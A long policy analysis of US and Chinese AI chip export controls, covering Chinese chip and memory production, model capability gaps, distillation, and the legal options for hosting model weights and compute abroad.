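Chinese chipmakers plan to raise their output of advanced wafers from about 30,000 a month in 2025 to more than 500,000 by 2030, which would require growth of about 76 percent a year. Huawei has moved up the launch of the training version of its next chip by nine months, to early 2027. Peddie (2026) notes in *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* that Huawei admits it can't keep up with demand. An earlier launch won't ease that shortage unless the factories can make more chips.

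### The limits set by memory, tools and foreign factories

American controls on high-bandwidth memory matter because no Chinese company can yet produce it in volume, according to Tom's Hardware's *The state of China's memory industry in 2026* (2026). Huawei designs its own memory but doesn't say who makes it, so outsiders can't easily estimate how many Ascend chips the company can finish.

The memory maker CXMT has started making small quantities of HBM3E, a type of high-bandwidth memory that SK Hynix and Samsung began selling in 2024. Asianet Newsable's *China's CXMT starts HBM3E production amid US semiconductor curbs* cites people familiar with CXMT who put it three to five years behind the leaders. Reuters reported in October that only 20 to 30 percent of CXMT's output meets the specification, compared with about 70 percent at SK Hynix. At a yield of 25 percent, CXMT has to make almost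 three times as many units as SK Hynix for each good one.

Chinese chipmakers can't buy extreme ultraviolet lithography machines. They print the finest layers in several passes with older machines, which takes longer and produces more faulty chips. Analysts cited by UDN think China will need at least ten years to make machines comparable to the ones it can't buy, and the most pessimistic say 50.

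Some Chinese designers avoided these problems by ordering from TSMC, and a few still had access to its 7-nanometre process until 19 November 2026. If Tarn's parent had designed a chip with a TPP well below the American limits to run its coding assistant, TSMC could have confirmed that the chip needed no licence and made it.

The November rule ended this by requiring chip factories to presume that any processor made on a 16- or 14-nanometre process or finer, with more than a set number of transistors, is a controlled AI chip. The Vanguard USA's *TSMC Reportedly Holds Shipments Under New BIS Chip Rule* (2026) explains that designers with a Chinese parent can no longer rebut the presumption unless they have approved or authorised status. No mainland Chinese company is on the American list of approved designers.

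TSMC responded by halting the affected orders until customers get licences. According to The Straits Times' *TSMC tightens China AI chip curbs*, the company will generally offer these customers only 28- and 40-nanometre processes, without high-bandwidth memory or advanced packaging. Most leading AI chips use 7-nanometre or finer processes. Samsung also suspended some deliveries. Its Chinese customers include ByteDance and Baidu's chip unit Kunlun, though Asianet Newsable's *TSMC, Samsung Reportedly Suspend Some Chip Deliveries To Chinese Customers* notes that the reporting didn't establish whether either was affected. The rule also covers many smartphone processors, which an industry insider expects to be licensed after some delay.

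The rule that pushed Chinese companies towards domestic chips also made those chips harder to produce. In the near term this supports the denial argument, because SMIC, China's main advanced foundry, now has to serve customers who used to have their chips made in Taiwan.

### The revised budgets for 2027

In early December Reuters reported that Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance were moving part of their 2027 Nvidia budgets to domestic suppliers. Tencent had planned to spend at least 30 billion yuan (about $4.5 billion) on Nvidia chips, according to The Straits Times' *Tencent, Alibaba, and ByteDance shift Nvidia budgets to domestic chips*. It is considering moving up to half of its budget for buying and renting those chips, and if it lost access to Nvidia altogether, it would spend most of the money with Chinese suppliers.

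Alibaba, which had planned to spend more than Tencent on Nvidia hardware overseas, will spend more on chips from its own unit, T-Head. ByteDance will put more into its own designs while still buying from Huawei and Cambricon. Tencent may give more business to Enflame, a chipmaker it backs. The three companies haven't settled the amounts because they don't yet know how strictly the United States will enforce the new rule.

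This is good evidence for the claim that lost Nvidia purchases become domestic orders. But companies can only buy as many domestic chips as are made, and Huawei already can't fill its orders. Half of Tencent's 30 billion yuan is about $2.2 billion, nearly a fifth of Huawei's expected AI chip revenue for 2026. If Alibaba and ByteDance each moved the same amount, the total for the three companies would be more than half of that revenue.

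Some of the money will therefore go toward higher prices. Huawei, Cambricon and two smaller chipmakers raised prices by 20 to 50 percent in September, before the rule came out. After a 50 percent increase, a given budget buys a third fewer chips. Some of the money may not go to chips. Reuters' sources expect Chinese cloud companies' AI investment to slow, and Tencent's overall spending to fall in 2027. Alibaba's chief executive said the company might lower its long-term target of 20 gigawatts of data centre capacity.

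### Beijing's limits on buying Nvidia chips

Chinese companies would probably have bought fewer Nvidia chips even without further US restrictions after 2024, because their own government was telling them not to buy them. In summer 2025 Huawei presented its latest chips to Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang and promised partial self-sufficiency in key AI components within three years. According to Wall Street Journal reporting cited in Spider's Web's *Kto nie używa krajowych chipów, jest zdrajcą* (2026), Ding set up a committee modelled on China's nuclear weapons programme and warned that anyone who resisted using domestic chips was a traitor.

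Officials then restricted purchases in several ways:

- In August 2025 regulators told companies to stop placing new orders for Nvidia's AI chips, according to Asia Financial.
- New data centres that receive any state funding may use only domestic AI chips.
- In January 2026 officials allowed H200 purchases only in exceptional cases.
- By May customs disputes, along with American demands to monitor how buyers used the chips, had held up H200 deliveries, according to Finance.ua's *Huawei готовится к доминированию на рынке ИИ-чипов Китая в 2026 году*.

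Local governments also subsidize domestic chips. Sun (2026), in *The Incentive Architecture Export Controls Cannot Reach*, reports that a development zone in Beijing refunds 40 percent of a company's computing costs if it uses domestic chips and 30 percent otherwise. The company therefore pays 60 yuan of every 100 with domestic chips and 70 with others, so domestic chips are cheaper unless the same work costs over about 17 percent more on them before the refund. The zone caps the refund at 20 million yuan per company, so the subsidy matters to a start-up but hardly at all to a company as large as Tencent.

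Morgan Stanley estimates that foreign chips fell from 90 percent of China's AI chip market in 2021 to under 60 percent in 2025. It is hard to say how much of this shift American rules caused, because American bans and Beijing's instructions both began during that period. Analysts cited in Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market* expected the shift to go much further. Market shares inside China leave out the Nvidia chips that Chinese companies rent abroad, so they overstate how independent the companies have become.

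The H200 is the best test of the dependence argument's first premise, that China would stay dependent on American chips if it could. The United States approved the sales and Chinese companies wanted the chips, but Beijing kept most of them out. The premise therefore holds for Chinese companies, but it did not hold for China as a whole in 2026.

Huang's supporters can reply that Beijing turned against Nvidia only because earlier American bans had shown that the supply of its chips was unreliable. *Jensen Huang saga to speed China's AI self-reliance*, a column in the state-run Global Times, argues much the same, calling substitution "an absolute, non-negotiable necessity" when a new regulation could cut off supply overnight. However, Sun traces China's use of subsidies and market access to promote domestic industries to the early 2000s, well before the chip bans.

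American officials also weakened their plan to keep China dependent on American chips by describing it in public. Commerce Secretary Lutnick said that selling China Nvidia's fourth-best chip would keep it dependent on American technology. Ding and other senior Chinese officials found this insulting, according to UDN, and regulators privately told companies to stop buying from Nvidia.

### Delays at Z.ai and Moonshot

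Z.ai planned to release GLM-5.5, a model with about 3 trillion parameters, in November 2026 but didn't. A person familiar with the company told Reuters that the new computing restrictions could delay the release until the first quarter of 2027 or later, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*.

The rule can't have caused most of the delay so far, because operators with existing Chinese tenants still have until February to get licences. The same source said better safeguards against distillation had already slowed the model's development.

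Moonshot is more exposed because it rents the computing power it trains on and prefers foreign providers. It has released a major model every six months: Kimi K2 in July 2025, K2.5 in January 2026 and K3 in July 2026. It expects the interval to grow to 12 months or more if it loses all its overseas computing. A person with knowledge of its operations thinks Kimi K4, which would have been due in January 2027 on the old schedule, might not appear until the middle of that year.

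That forecast describes the worst case, and Moonshot is trying to avoid it by renting in Europe and approaching Chinese chipmakers. But The Information reports that the company has already scrapped a $150 million deal to use Blackwell chips in Indonesia. Paul Triolo of the consulting firm DGA-Albright Stonebridge says in VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026) that Moonshot and Alibaba depend more on overseas Nvidia chips than other Chinese developers do.

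Chip shortages also affect models after their release. When Moonshot launched Kimi K2 in 2025, it had to acknowledge complaints that the model was slow, and Mint's *China has top-flight AI models. But it is struggling to run them* argued that the restrictions had hindered running models more than training them. A year later, Moonshot stopped accepting new paying customers two days after it began selling subscriptions to K3, because it had run out of computing power. Such a shortage costs a developer revenue even if its model scores well on benchmarks.

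### How far behind are Chinese models?

The US government's estimates come from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which is part of the Commerce Department. CAISI treats each model as a student and each benchmark task as an exam question. It gives model *i* an ability θᵢ and task *j* a difficulty δⱼ, and assumes that the chance of success is:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − δⱼ))

A model has a 50 percent chance of solving a task whose difficulty equals its ability. CAISI finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit the test results, then looks for the date when American models reached the Chinese model's level.

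DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 on CAISI's ability scale, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. Every 200 points triples the odds of solving a task, so GPT-5.5's odds were about 12 times as high. CAISI (2026) put V4 Pro roughly level with GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight months earlier.

| Chinese model | Evaluator | Estimated gap |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | CAISI | 8 months |
| GLM-5.2, June 2026, overall | CAISI | 6 months |
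| GLM-5.2, June 2026, cyber tasks | CAISI | 4 months |
| Kimi K3, July 2026 | Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger on AI | At least 4 months, probably 6 |

The gaps for GLM-5.2 are based on CAISI's assessment, which found it comparable to a December 2025 model overall and a February 2026 model on cyber tasks. In *On Kimi K3*, Zvi thinks K3 does better on benchmarks than in practice, and notes that its preliminary score was exactly on the existing Chinese trend.

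The benchmarks DeepSeek chose suggested a gap of only two months for V4 Pro. CAISI's estimate is more convincing because it chose its tests before seeing the results and included private ones, which a developer can't train for. But CAISI belongs to the same department that writes the export rules, so outside confirmation is useful. The UK AI Security Institute estimated that open models were four to seven months behind, compared with six to ten at the start of 2025, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

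The gap also depends on the task. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a test in which models tried to turn 41 known browser flaws into working attacks. The leading American models gained full control of the target in 20 cases on average, and K3 in none.

Researchers also disagree about the trend. CAISI's chart shows the American lead growing, while The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* cites an independent index that shows a roughly steady gap. Bloomberg Intelligence found that the gap had shrunk to a record low of 3 percent by October, according to The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026).

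That 3 percent compares two scores on one benchmark, LiveBench: 81.1 for the best DeepSeek model and 83.4 for Anthropic's best. The DeepSeek model lost about 14 percent more points (18.9 against 16.6). Scores tend to bunch together as models approach full marks, so a small gap in scores doesn't mean the weaker model is only a few months behind. Rankings also change quickly. Kimi K3 was third in the world on another index in July and ninth by September, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026).

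These estimates all predate the November rule, so they can't show its effect. In late November, Ahmed (2026) warned in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that the gap could reach nine months. A gap of the same length may also represent a larger difference in capability than it used to, because models now improve faster.

### How efficient training and distillation narrow the gap

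If the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor of g each year, a developer with 1/R of its rival's training compute can match the rival's model after this many years:

t = ln(R) / ln(g)

Barnett cites estimates of g from 3 to 60. The table gives the delay in months for those two values and one in between.

| Share of the rival's training compute | g = 3 | g = 10 | g = 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
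| A half | 7.6 | 3.6 | 2.0 |
| A fifth | 17.6 | 8.4 | 4.7 |
| A tenth | 25.2 | 12.0 | 6.7 |

With Bernstein's figure of 14 percent, the delay would be about 21 months at the slow rate and six at the fast one. The measured gap of six to eight months is near the short end. One reason may be that training a leading model takes only part of a country's compute, as the researcher Lennart Heim has argued, so a Chinese developer can concentrate its chips on one large training run. That leaves the country fewer chips for experiments and serving customers.

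The formula assumes both sides learn of new methods at the same time. A Chinese developer that invents its own can do better than the formula predicts, at least until others copy it. Z.ai says a new design lets GLM-5.4, with 750 billion parameters, match models three or four times its size. But American developers can use published methods too, and they have more chips. Efficiency alone therefore helps a developer with few chips reach a given level of performance, but doesn't necessarily help it catch up.

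Distillation mainly helps whoever is behind, because a developer learns most from a model that is stronger than its own. In September 2026, Anthropic said it had linked nearly 200 million exchanges with its models to suspected distillation by Chinese developers, including Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found in a joint November report that "much of the PRC's apparent progress" rests on capabilities taken from American models.

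Moonshot denies that distillation explains K3's performance and credits changes to the model's architecture. Zvi thinks distillation from Claude clearly contributed to K3's performance but doesn't come close to fully explaining it. He points out that K3 was the largest open model so far, with 2.8 trillion parameters, and that its size explains many of its gains. Still, a person familiar with Moonshot told Reuters that stronger safeguards at Anthropic and OpenAI had slowed the company's work, and that it had begun distilling models from Google and Meta instead.

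Kyle Chan of Brookings expects the safeguards to affect Chinese developers sooner than the chip rule does. Developers use other models' answers mostly in post-training, which they repeat for every minor release to refine the model for particular tasks. Limits on rented chips matter more for the large pretraining runs behind a new flagship model, which need big clusters. If the gap widens in early 2027, the safeguards may have contributed more than the chip rule.

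### Effects in the short run and the long run

For the next year or two, the evidence mostly supports the argument that chip restrictions slow China. Chinese developers want more compute than they can get and expect delays, and domestic chip factories already sell everything they make. Chan told Congress that the controls "have stimulated China's own semiconductor development efforts", but also expects the gap between Chinese and American models to widen in the near term.

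Demand doesn't limit Chinese chipmakers during this period, so money from extra customers can't help them much. Those customers' engineering help may matter more. Each developer that rewrites its software for Huawei's Ascend chips finds faults, helps Huawei fix them, and makes it easier for the next company to switch. The developer also has less reason to return to Nvidia later.

Triolo calls 2027 "a critical year" for finding out whether Huawei's systems can sustain long training runs. Over a longer period, higher prices and guaranteed orders can pay for new factories. Bradsher and Satariano report in *Huawei is becoming more indispensable for China's AI* that experts expect a large gap in chip quality to remain until around 2030. If China then had plenty of adequate chips, American controls would have delayed it by several years but would no longer have much effect.

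Sun argues that controls can reinforce the behaviour they are meant to stop. They make Chinese companies depend more on subsidised domestic computing, which gives them more reason to follow the state's priorities and to look for capabilities wherever they can, including through distillation. That leads to calls for tighter controls, and the cycle repeats. Sun says the cycle would break down if domestic chips became too weak to train competitive models. In May 2026 he thought this was still some way off, but Moonshot's warning suggests it may now be closer for companies that relied on rented Nvidia chips.

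Both arguments also depend on what Washington would do with its advantage. China's dependence on American chips gives the United States influence only if it can credibly threaten to stop sales, but each time it has stopped them, Chinese buyers have gained another reason to leave American suppliers. A lead gained by denying China chips is useful only if someone uses the time well. Qian asked people in Washington how large a lead would let the United States slow down safely and got no clear answer, which leaves no point at which the controls have achieved enough.

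### What a fair comparison would need

A fair assessment of chip restrictions would compare China today with China as it would be without them, rather than with China in 2021, because China would have changed anyway. That means estimating how many American chips Beijing would have let its companies buy if the United States had never banned any. The assessment would also have to account for what American developers would have lost, since scarce chips sold to China would not have gone to them.

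A study would also need to estimate the effect of each type of control separately. A ban on finished chips brings customers to Huawei, while restrictions on memory, chipmaking tools and foundries make it harder for Huawei to supply them. A study that treated all the controls as one policy could find little effect on Chinese chip production if two large effects cancelled each other out.

The American ban on memory sales to China covers only high-bandwidth memory, so ordinary computer memory offers a comparison. The Chinese company CXMT's share of the world market for ordinary memory rose from at most 2 percent in 2021 to 9.5 percent by the second quarter of 2026, even though its foreign competitors Samsung and SK Hynix make memory in China. So Chinese companies can grow quickly without a foreign sales ban to protect them. In high-bandwidth memory, which the ban covers, CXMT has barely started.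 The comparison is imperfect because high-bandwidth memory is much harder to make, and a worldwide shortage has recently raised profits on all memory.

The next year will provide a better test, because Chinese developers differ in how much they depend on foreign chips. If the November rule has a large effect, Moonshot and Alibaba should fall behind DeepSeek, which trains in China and has worked closely with Huawei. If all three slow down equally, stronger safeguards against distillation are a more likely cause. Researchers would have to test the models on the same private benchmarks before and after the rule. They would also have to find out which chips each developer used, and Chinese companies now have strong reasons to hide that information.

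## Where developers keep their models and compute

DeepSeek trains its models in China, while Moonshot rents chips abroad. A developer can also train a model in one country, store the weights in another and sell the model's answers to customers in a third. Export rules treat each of these steps differently, and some of the steps leave copies that the developer can't get back.

### Five ways to serve foreign users

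Suppose Tarn's parent trains a model in Shenzhen and wants customers for it in Europe. The model has more than 2 trillion parameters, enough to fall under China's draft catalogue, Announcement 48. The table shows the company's options and how the American rules would apply to an American developer that did the same.

| Way of serving users | Who holds the weights | Can the developer undo it? | American rules, December 2026 | Chinese draft |
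|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over a network from home | The developer | Yes, at once | No licence, unless the Commerce Department issues another order like the one in June | Not an export |
| On its own servers abroad | The developer | Yes, by deleting the copy | A Chinese developer needs a licence for AI chips anywhere; an American one needs none in most countries | Licence, automatic in lower-risk cases |
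| On rented servers abroad | The developer, on another company's machines | Mostly, but the host could have made a copy | Licence to provide Chinese developers with more than 757 H100s; none for American tenants in most countries | Licence, perhaps automatic |
| By licensing the weights to a customer | The customer | Only if the customer cooperates | No licence for most customers, but limits on embargoed countries and listed companies | Licence |
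| By publishing the weights | Anyone | No | No licence | Automatic licence |

The state news agency Xinhua reported on 16 October that MOFCOM's test is whether restricted technology moves from inside China to outside. Selling a model's answers from Shenzhen therefore isn't an export, but the law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal warns that this exclusion covers only the service. If the developer also sent the customer controlled files or technical documents, it would have to assess those separately. The firm adds that a developer can't avoid the rules by keeping the intellectual property and licensing the weights, because the customer still gains the ability to run the model.

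The draft also excludes "lightweight" deployment on a customer's own device, such as a phone or laptop, even though the weights leave China. A model small enough for a phone would rarely be among the most powerful, but it could fall under the draft by ranking in a global top ten. MOFCOM hasn't defined "lightweight", so a developer that shrank its flagship model to fit on a customer's office server would take a risk by relying on the exclusion.

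A model's intended use can matter as much as how the developer delivers it. Yuyuantantian, a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster, explains that sufficiently capable AI agents would need an export licence, but MOFCOM would ban the export of agent technology used only or mainly for critical infrastructure, defence or core government work. Tarn's parent might get a licence for a general office agent, but not for one built to run the power grid.

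### Owned servers and rented servers

China's Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) would grant automatic licences for computing centres that Chinese companies build and run abroad. Exports under these licences could "proceed upon registration", according to the English version of the ministry's remarks in Global Times' *China's proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety*. The ministry considers the risk fairly easy to control when a developer uses its own cloud, which makes sense because no outside company has physical access to the weights.

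American law, by contrast, makes it easier to rent chips than to buy them. Tarn's parent needs a licence to buy H100s for its own servers but can rent a few hundred from a large German operator without one. It could therefore get Chinese permission most easily for its own servers, but would struggle to fill them with Nvidia chips. It could use Chinese chips instead, but Huawei can't fill its existing orders, and BIS warned in May 2025 that using Huawei's Ascend chips may break American export rules.

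It is unclear whether rented servers would qualify for an automatic licence. MOFCOM mentioned a developer's own cloud "and other" situations with controllable risk. Servers in a locked cage that only the developer's staff can enter might qualify, but a shared cloud run by an American company seems less likely to.

### The first registrations

DeepSeek and MiniMax, another Chinese developer, were the first known users of MOFCOM's interim registration. Within a week of the announcement, both had registered, released models openly and authorised their use abroad, according to Yuyuantantian. MiniMax said its registration covered some recent and some upcoming models, according to Reuters reporting in Lianhe Zaobao's *中国官媒：DeepSeek和MiniMax完成AI模型出海登记*.

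Registering an export notifies China's Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) but isn't a permit, so The Business Times' *DeepSeek, MiniMax win approval to deploy models overseas, state media says* (2026) overstates the registrations by calling them approval. The article still suggests that developers think they should register an open release, although the form didn't make clear whether they had to.

DeepSeek registered even though, by ChinaTalk's count, its models were still below the draft's size and compute thresholds. It may have done so because one of its models was in a top-ten ranking, because it had a larger model coming, or as a precaution.

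Two lawyers at the Beijing firm Dacheng who took part in discussions of the draft told Yuyuantantian that officials had kept adjusting some of its AI entries as the industry changed and had adopted many of the companies' suggestions. Companies now want clearer instructions.

### A Beijing developer in Malaysia, Germany and Brazil

Suppose a developer headquartered in Beijing rents 5,000 of the 20,000 H100s in a Malaysian data centre. It uses them to train a model with 2.4 trillion parameters, 95 billion of them active, on 36 trillion tokens. Then it copies the weights to Germany and sells the model's answers to customers in Brazil.

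The developer is training on 5,000 chips in Malaysia, far above the limit of 757, so the Malaysian operator needs a licence from BIS. If the operator was already serving the developer when the November rule came out, it has until 17 February 2027 to get one. The training takes about 2 × 10^25 operations, or about 120 days at 40 percent of the chips' top 16-bit speed. A run that began on 19 November would continue for another month after the deadline. The developer uses only a quarter of the data centre, so it isn't the "primary" user under BIS's reading of the older ultimate-parent test.

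The Chinese rules apply earlier, when engineers in Beijing send their training code to Malaysia. The draft covers source code and training methods for a model this large, so the developer would probably need a licence under the final rule. MOFCOM promises automatic licences for joint research that uses foreign resources, but renting a foreign company's servers is unlikely to qualify. For now the developer might only have to register, and even that is uncertain because the developer is neither selling nor licensing the code.

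**Copying the weights to Germany.** Holland & Knight note that the November rule removed the American control on weights and the related foreign direct product rule. Training the model on Nvidia chips therefore doesn't by itself put it under BIS's jurisdiction. The copy doesn't seem to be a Chinese export under MOFCOM's test either, because the weights go from Malaysia to Germany and have never been in China. If the developer brought the model home to China for its final training, copying it from there to Germany would need a licence. Developers that train abroad therefore have a reason to finish training there.

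Beijing might not accept that literal reading. When it reversed Meta's purchase of Manus, it considered where engineers had built the technology as well as where the company was. It could argue that weights made abroad with restricted Chinese code contain that code's technology.

The American limit also applies if the developer runs its model in Germany. The developer can rent up to 757 H100s there, if the operator has no other Chinese customers and those chips make up no more than half of the site. Stored at one byte per parameter, the weights fill 30 H100s, so 757 could hold at most 25 copies, and fewer in practice because each copy also needs memory for the conversations it is handling. A German company couldn't avoid the rule by building the servers itself with few American parts because, as Jones Day explains, the usual exemption for a small share of American content doesn't apply here.

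Copying the weights once shouldn't make the Malaysian and German sites "linked data centers". But if the developer ran the model at both sites and moved requests between them according to demand, BIS might count the sites together.

**Selling answers in Brazil.** Brazil is one of the five countries where most buyers of AI chips now need a licence, but this sale sends no chips there. The sale is also not a technology export under MOFCOM's test. Although all the users are Brazilian, the German operator still has to count the chips as computing for a Chinese company because its tenant is Chinese.

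The developer could avoid most of this by running the model for its Brazilian customers in Beijing. The extra delay would barely matter, because a language model usually takes several seconds to write an answer. A round trip to São Paulo through optical fibre takes at least 0.18 seconds from Beijing, compared with 0.10 seconds from Frankfurt. The better reason to use computers abroad is that the developer can't get enough good chips at home.

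### American compute in the Gulf

The United States has encouraged its own developers to put computing in the United Arab Emirates, which has plenty of money and energy. At first, each large shipment needed a licence. Microsoft said in November 2025 that it had received licences to ship chips equivalent to 60,400 A100s there. It described the licences' cybersecurity and national security conditions only in general terms. G42, an Abu Dhabi company, is building a large data centre there called Stargate UAE, which OpenAI and Oracle are to operate.

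In July 2026 BIS replaced many of these licences with a list of approved recipients, as Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026) describes. The Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026) names three groups that can receive advanced AI chips there without a licence:

- UAE government agencies, including the armed forces, but not state-owned companies or government contractors;
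- G42 and its subsidiary Core42;
- Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI, with their subsidiaries.

The November rule kept this arrangement. For G42 and Core42, the approval expires on 6 April 2027, 270 days after the rule took effect. BIS expects the two companies to "become U.S. companies" by then or apply again, but it doesn't explain what becoming a U.S. company would involve. It is asking two foreign companies to come under U.S. rules, whereas companies usually move to escape a government's rules.

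Anthropic isn't on the July list. It can ask BIS for approval, and the commerce secretary has 30 days to decide after consulting the State Department and the national security adviser. It might also be able to rent servers from Amazon in the UAE. The rule requires the recipient and "all end users" of the chips to be approved, but it's unclear whether a company that only rents computing is an end user. BIS has previously advised that a cloud customer receives no goods, which suggests the renter isn't one.

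The July rule covers who may have the chips in much more detail than how holders must protect them. BIS looks at an applicant's record and ability to comply, and keeps an export control officer in the country. Approval doesn't override the end-use rules, so Core42 would still need a licence to rent more than 757 H100s to Alibaba.

The AI Diffusion Rule had been more specific. It set baseline security obligations for approved data centres, due to start on 15 January 2026, according to Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025). The November rule abolished that approval scheme. BIS can still write similar conditions into individual licences, but outsiders usually can't see them.

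### Choosing customers, hosts and staff

Some developers refuse customers they could legally serve. Since September 2025, Anthropic has turned away companies that are more than half owned, directly or indirectly, by companies based in countries it doesn't serve, including China. Tarn therefore can't buy access to Claude from Singapore, although no export rule forbids the sale.

This differs from BIS's ultimate-parent test. Suppose three unrelated Chinese companies each own 20 percent of a start-up headquartered in Singapore. None of them is its parent, so the start-up could pass BIS's test, but Anthropic would probably refuse it because Chinese companies together own 60 percent.

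Ownership checks work best when customers are honest about who owns them. The policy probably stopped Chinese subsidiaries from buying access openly, but the suspected distillation that Anthropic reported a year later suggests that determined users found other ways to get access.

The Straits Times reports that Chinese developers such as Z.ai sell through American clouds. Once a developer has published its weights, the cloud company can download them. Since November this has also had another advantage for the developer. If Amazon runs a published Chinese model on its own chips in Ireland for its own customers, the computing is probably not "for" the Chinese developer, even if it uses 5,000 H100s. If the developer rented those chips and sold the service itself, the limit of 757 would apply. A deal that gave the developer a share of Amazon's revenue would be harder to classify.

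The Chinese draft could slow such deals for new models, though models already on a foreign cloud could stay there. Alex Colville of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute told the South China Morning Post that compliance work could delay or prevent partnerships with global clouds for the most capable open models (Shivam, 2026, *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem*). He also said it was unclear what MOFCOM's promise of immediate clearance would mean in practice.

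Developers also have to decide which of their own employees may handle the weights. The order Anthropic received in June 2026 is the clearest case of a requirement to separate staff by nationality. Microsoft separated staff by location rather than nationality in July 2025, when it stopped using engineers in China to support the US Defense Department's cloud after ProPublica exposed the practice. The UAE rule instead makes it easier to share some controlled technology with UAE nationals at approved organisations.

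Federal law restricts discrimination by citizenship, so American employers can't separate staff by nationality just to be cautious. They can do so only where export rules require it. General Motors paid $365,000 in 2023 to settle a complaint that its export checks had placed unfair demands on non-citizens. With the control on weights gone, an American developer has less legal basis for keeping foreign engineers away from its models, even if it worries about spying.

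### Protecting the weights

Under American export regulations, sending or storing unclassified software or technology abroad isn't an export if strong end-to-end encryption protects it and nobody deliberately stores it in Russia or an arms-embargoed country. Giving someone abroad the decryption key can be an export. An American developer can therefore keep an encrypted backup of its weights in Frankfurt without exporting them. To serve users from Frankfurt, it has to decrypt the weights there, which is an export but currently needs no licence. MOFCOM's published answers on its draft, which IThome reproduced in full, contain no similar exemption.

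Limiting how much data can leave a data centre protects model weights from theft, and it suits language models well because text takes up little space. Suppose a data centre holds a model with 2.4 trillion parameters at one byte each and sends users a million tokens a second. At about four bytes a token, the answers need a connection of only 32 megabits a second. A thief using that whole connection would need about a week to copy the weights, and customers would notice at once that the service had stopped. Using only 1 percent of the connection to avoid detection, the thief would need almost two years.

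These limits don't stop distillation, which uses a model's answers rather than its weights. They also don't stop someone from carrying the weights out on a drive, so developers combine them with restrictions on access. When Anthropic introduced stronger safeguards in May 2025, it described more than 100 security controls, including limits on data leaving the systems that hold the weights and a requirement that two people approve access to the weights. OpenAI has published a similar outline. Outsiders can learn from these accounts which kinds of protection a company uses, but not how well they work, and companies have good reasons not to publish the details.

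Each additional site also gives thieves another chance to steal a model's weights. If the chance of theft at each site were 2 percent a year, and the sites were independent, a developer with ten sites would face a risk of about 18 percent a year. Real sites differ in security, and they aren't fully independent, because one stolen password might open all of them. Still, because more sites generally mean more risk, a developer might run its best model in only a few places and weaker ones more widely.

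A developer whose weights are stolen has usually not broken export law, since the thief moved them. It could still face penalties if it had promised particular safeguards as a condition of a licence. Before November 2026, a developer could also have followed every rule on sending weights abroad and still had security weak enough for a burglar in California to steal them.

### Do restrictions spread models or concentrate them?

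Some argue that restrictions make developers publish their weights or spread copies early. A developer that expects a licence requirement will find it easier to release a model now than later, and neither government restricts published weights. A shortage of chips also gives developers a reason to publish, because foreign cloud companies can then supply the computing.

There is little evidence that developers are rushing to publish models. MiniMax registered upcoming models as well as recent ones, but a company would do that just to comply with the rule. Z.ai had perhaps the strongest reason to hurry, since GLM-5.5 would exceed the draft's size threshold, but it delayed the release. Developers can't publish unfinished models, and the promise of automatic licences gives them less reason to hurry, unless they expect MOFCOM to withdraw it.

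Restrictions may instead lead developers to keep their assets at home. Under the Chinese draft, the simplest lawful product is a service run from China. Jincheng Tongda & Neal advises developers to decide early in product design which functions they can provide from China and which need servers abroad. Because the draft is so recent, it is not yet clear whether developers are following this advice.

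The evidence about chips is much better, but it is mixed. The H20 restriction of 2025 spread Chinese computing across more countries, because Alibaba and ByteDance could still rent computing power in South-east Asia. The limit on renting is bringing at least some of that computing back to China, though Moonshot has looked for servers in Europe. The effect of each restriction depended on whether firms still had a lawful alternative abroad, and how large it was.

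American developers have had less reason to do either. The US control on weights never operated, so it can't have made them keep their models at home, and the UAE rule encourages them to build abroad. The June order restricted who could use Anthropic's models, so moving the servers to another country would not have helped.
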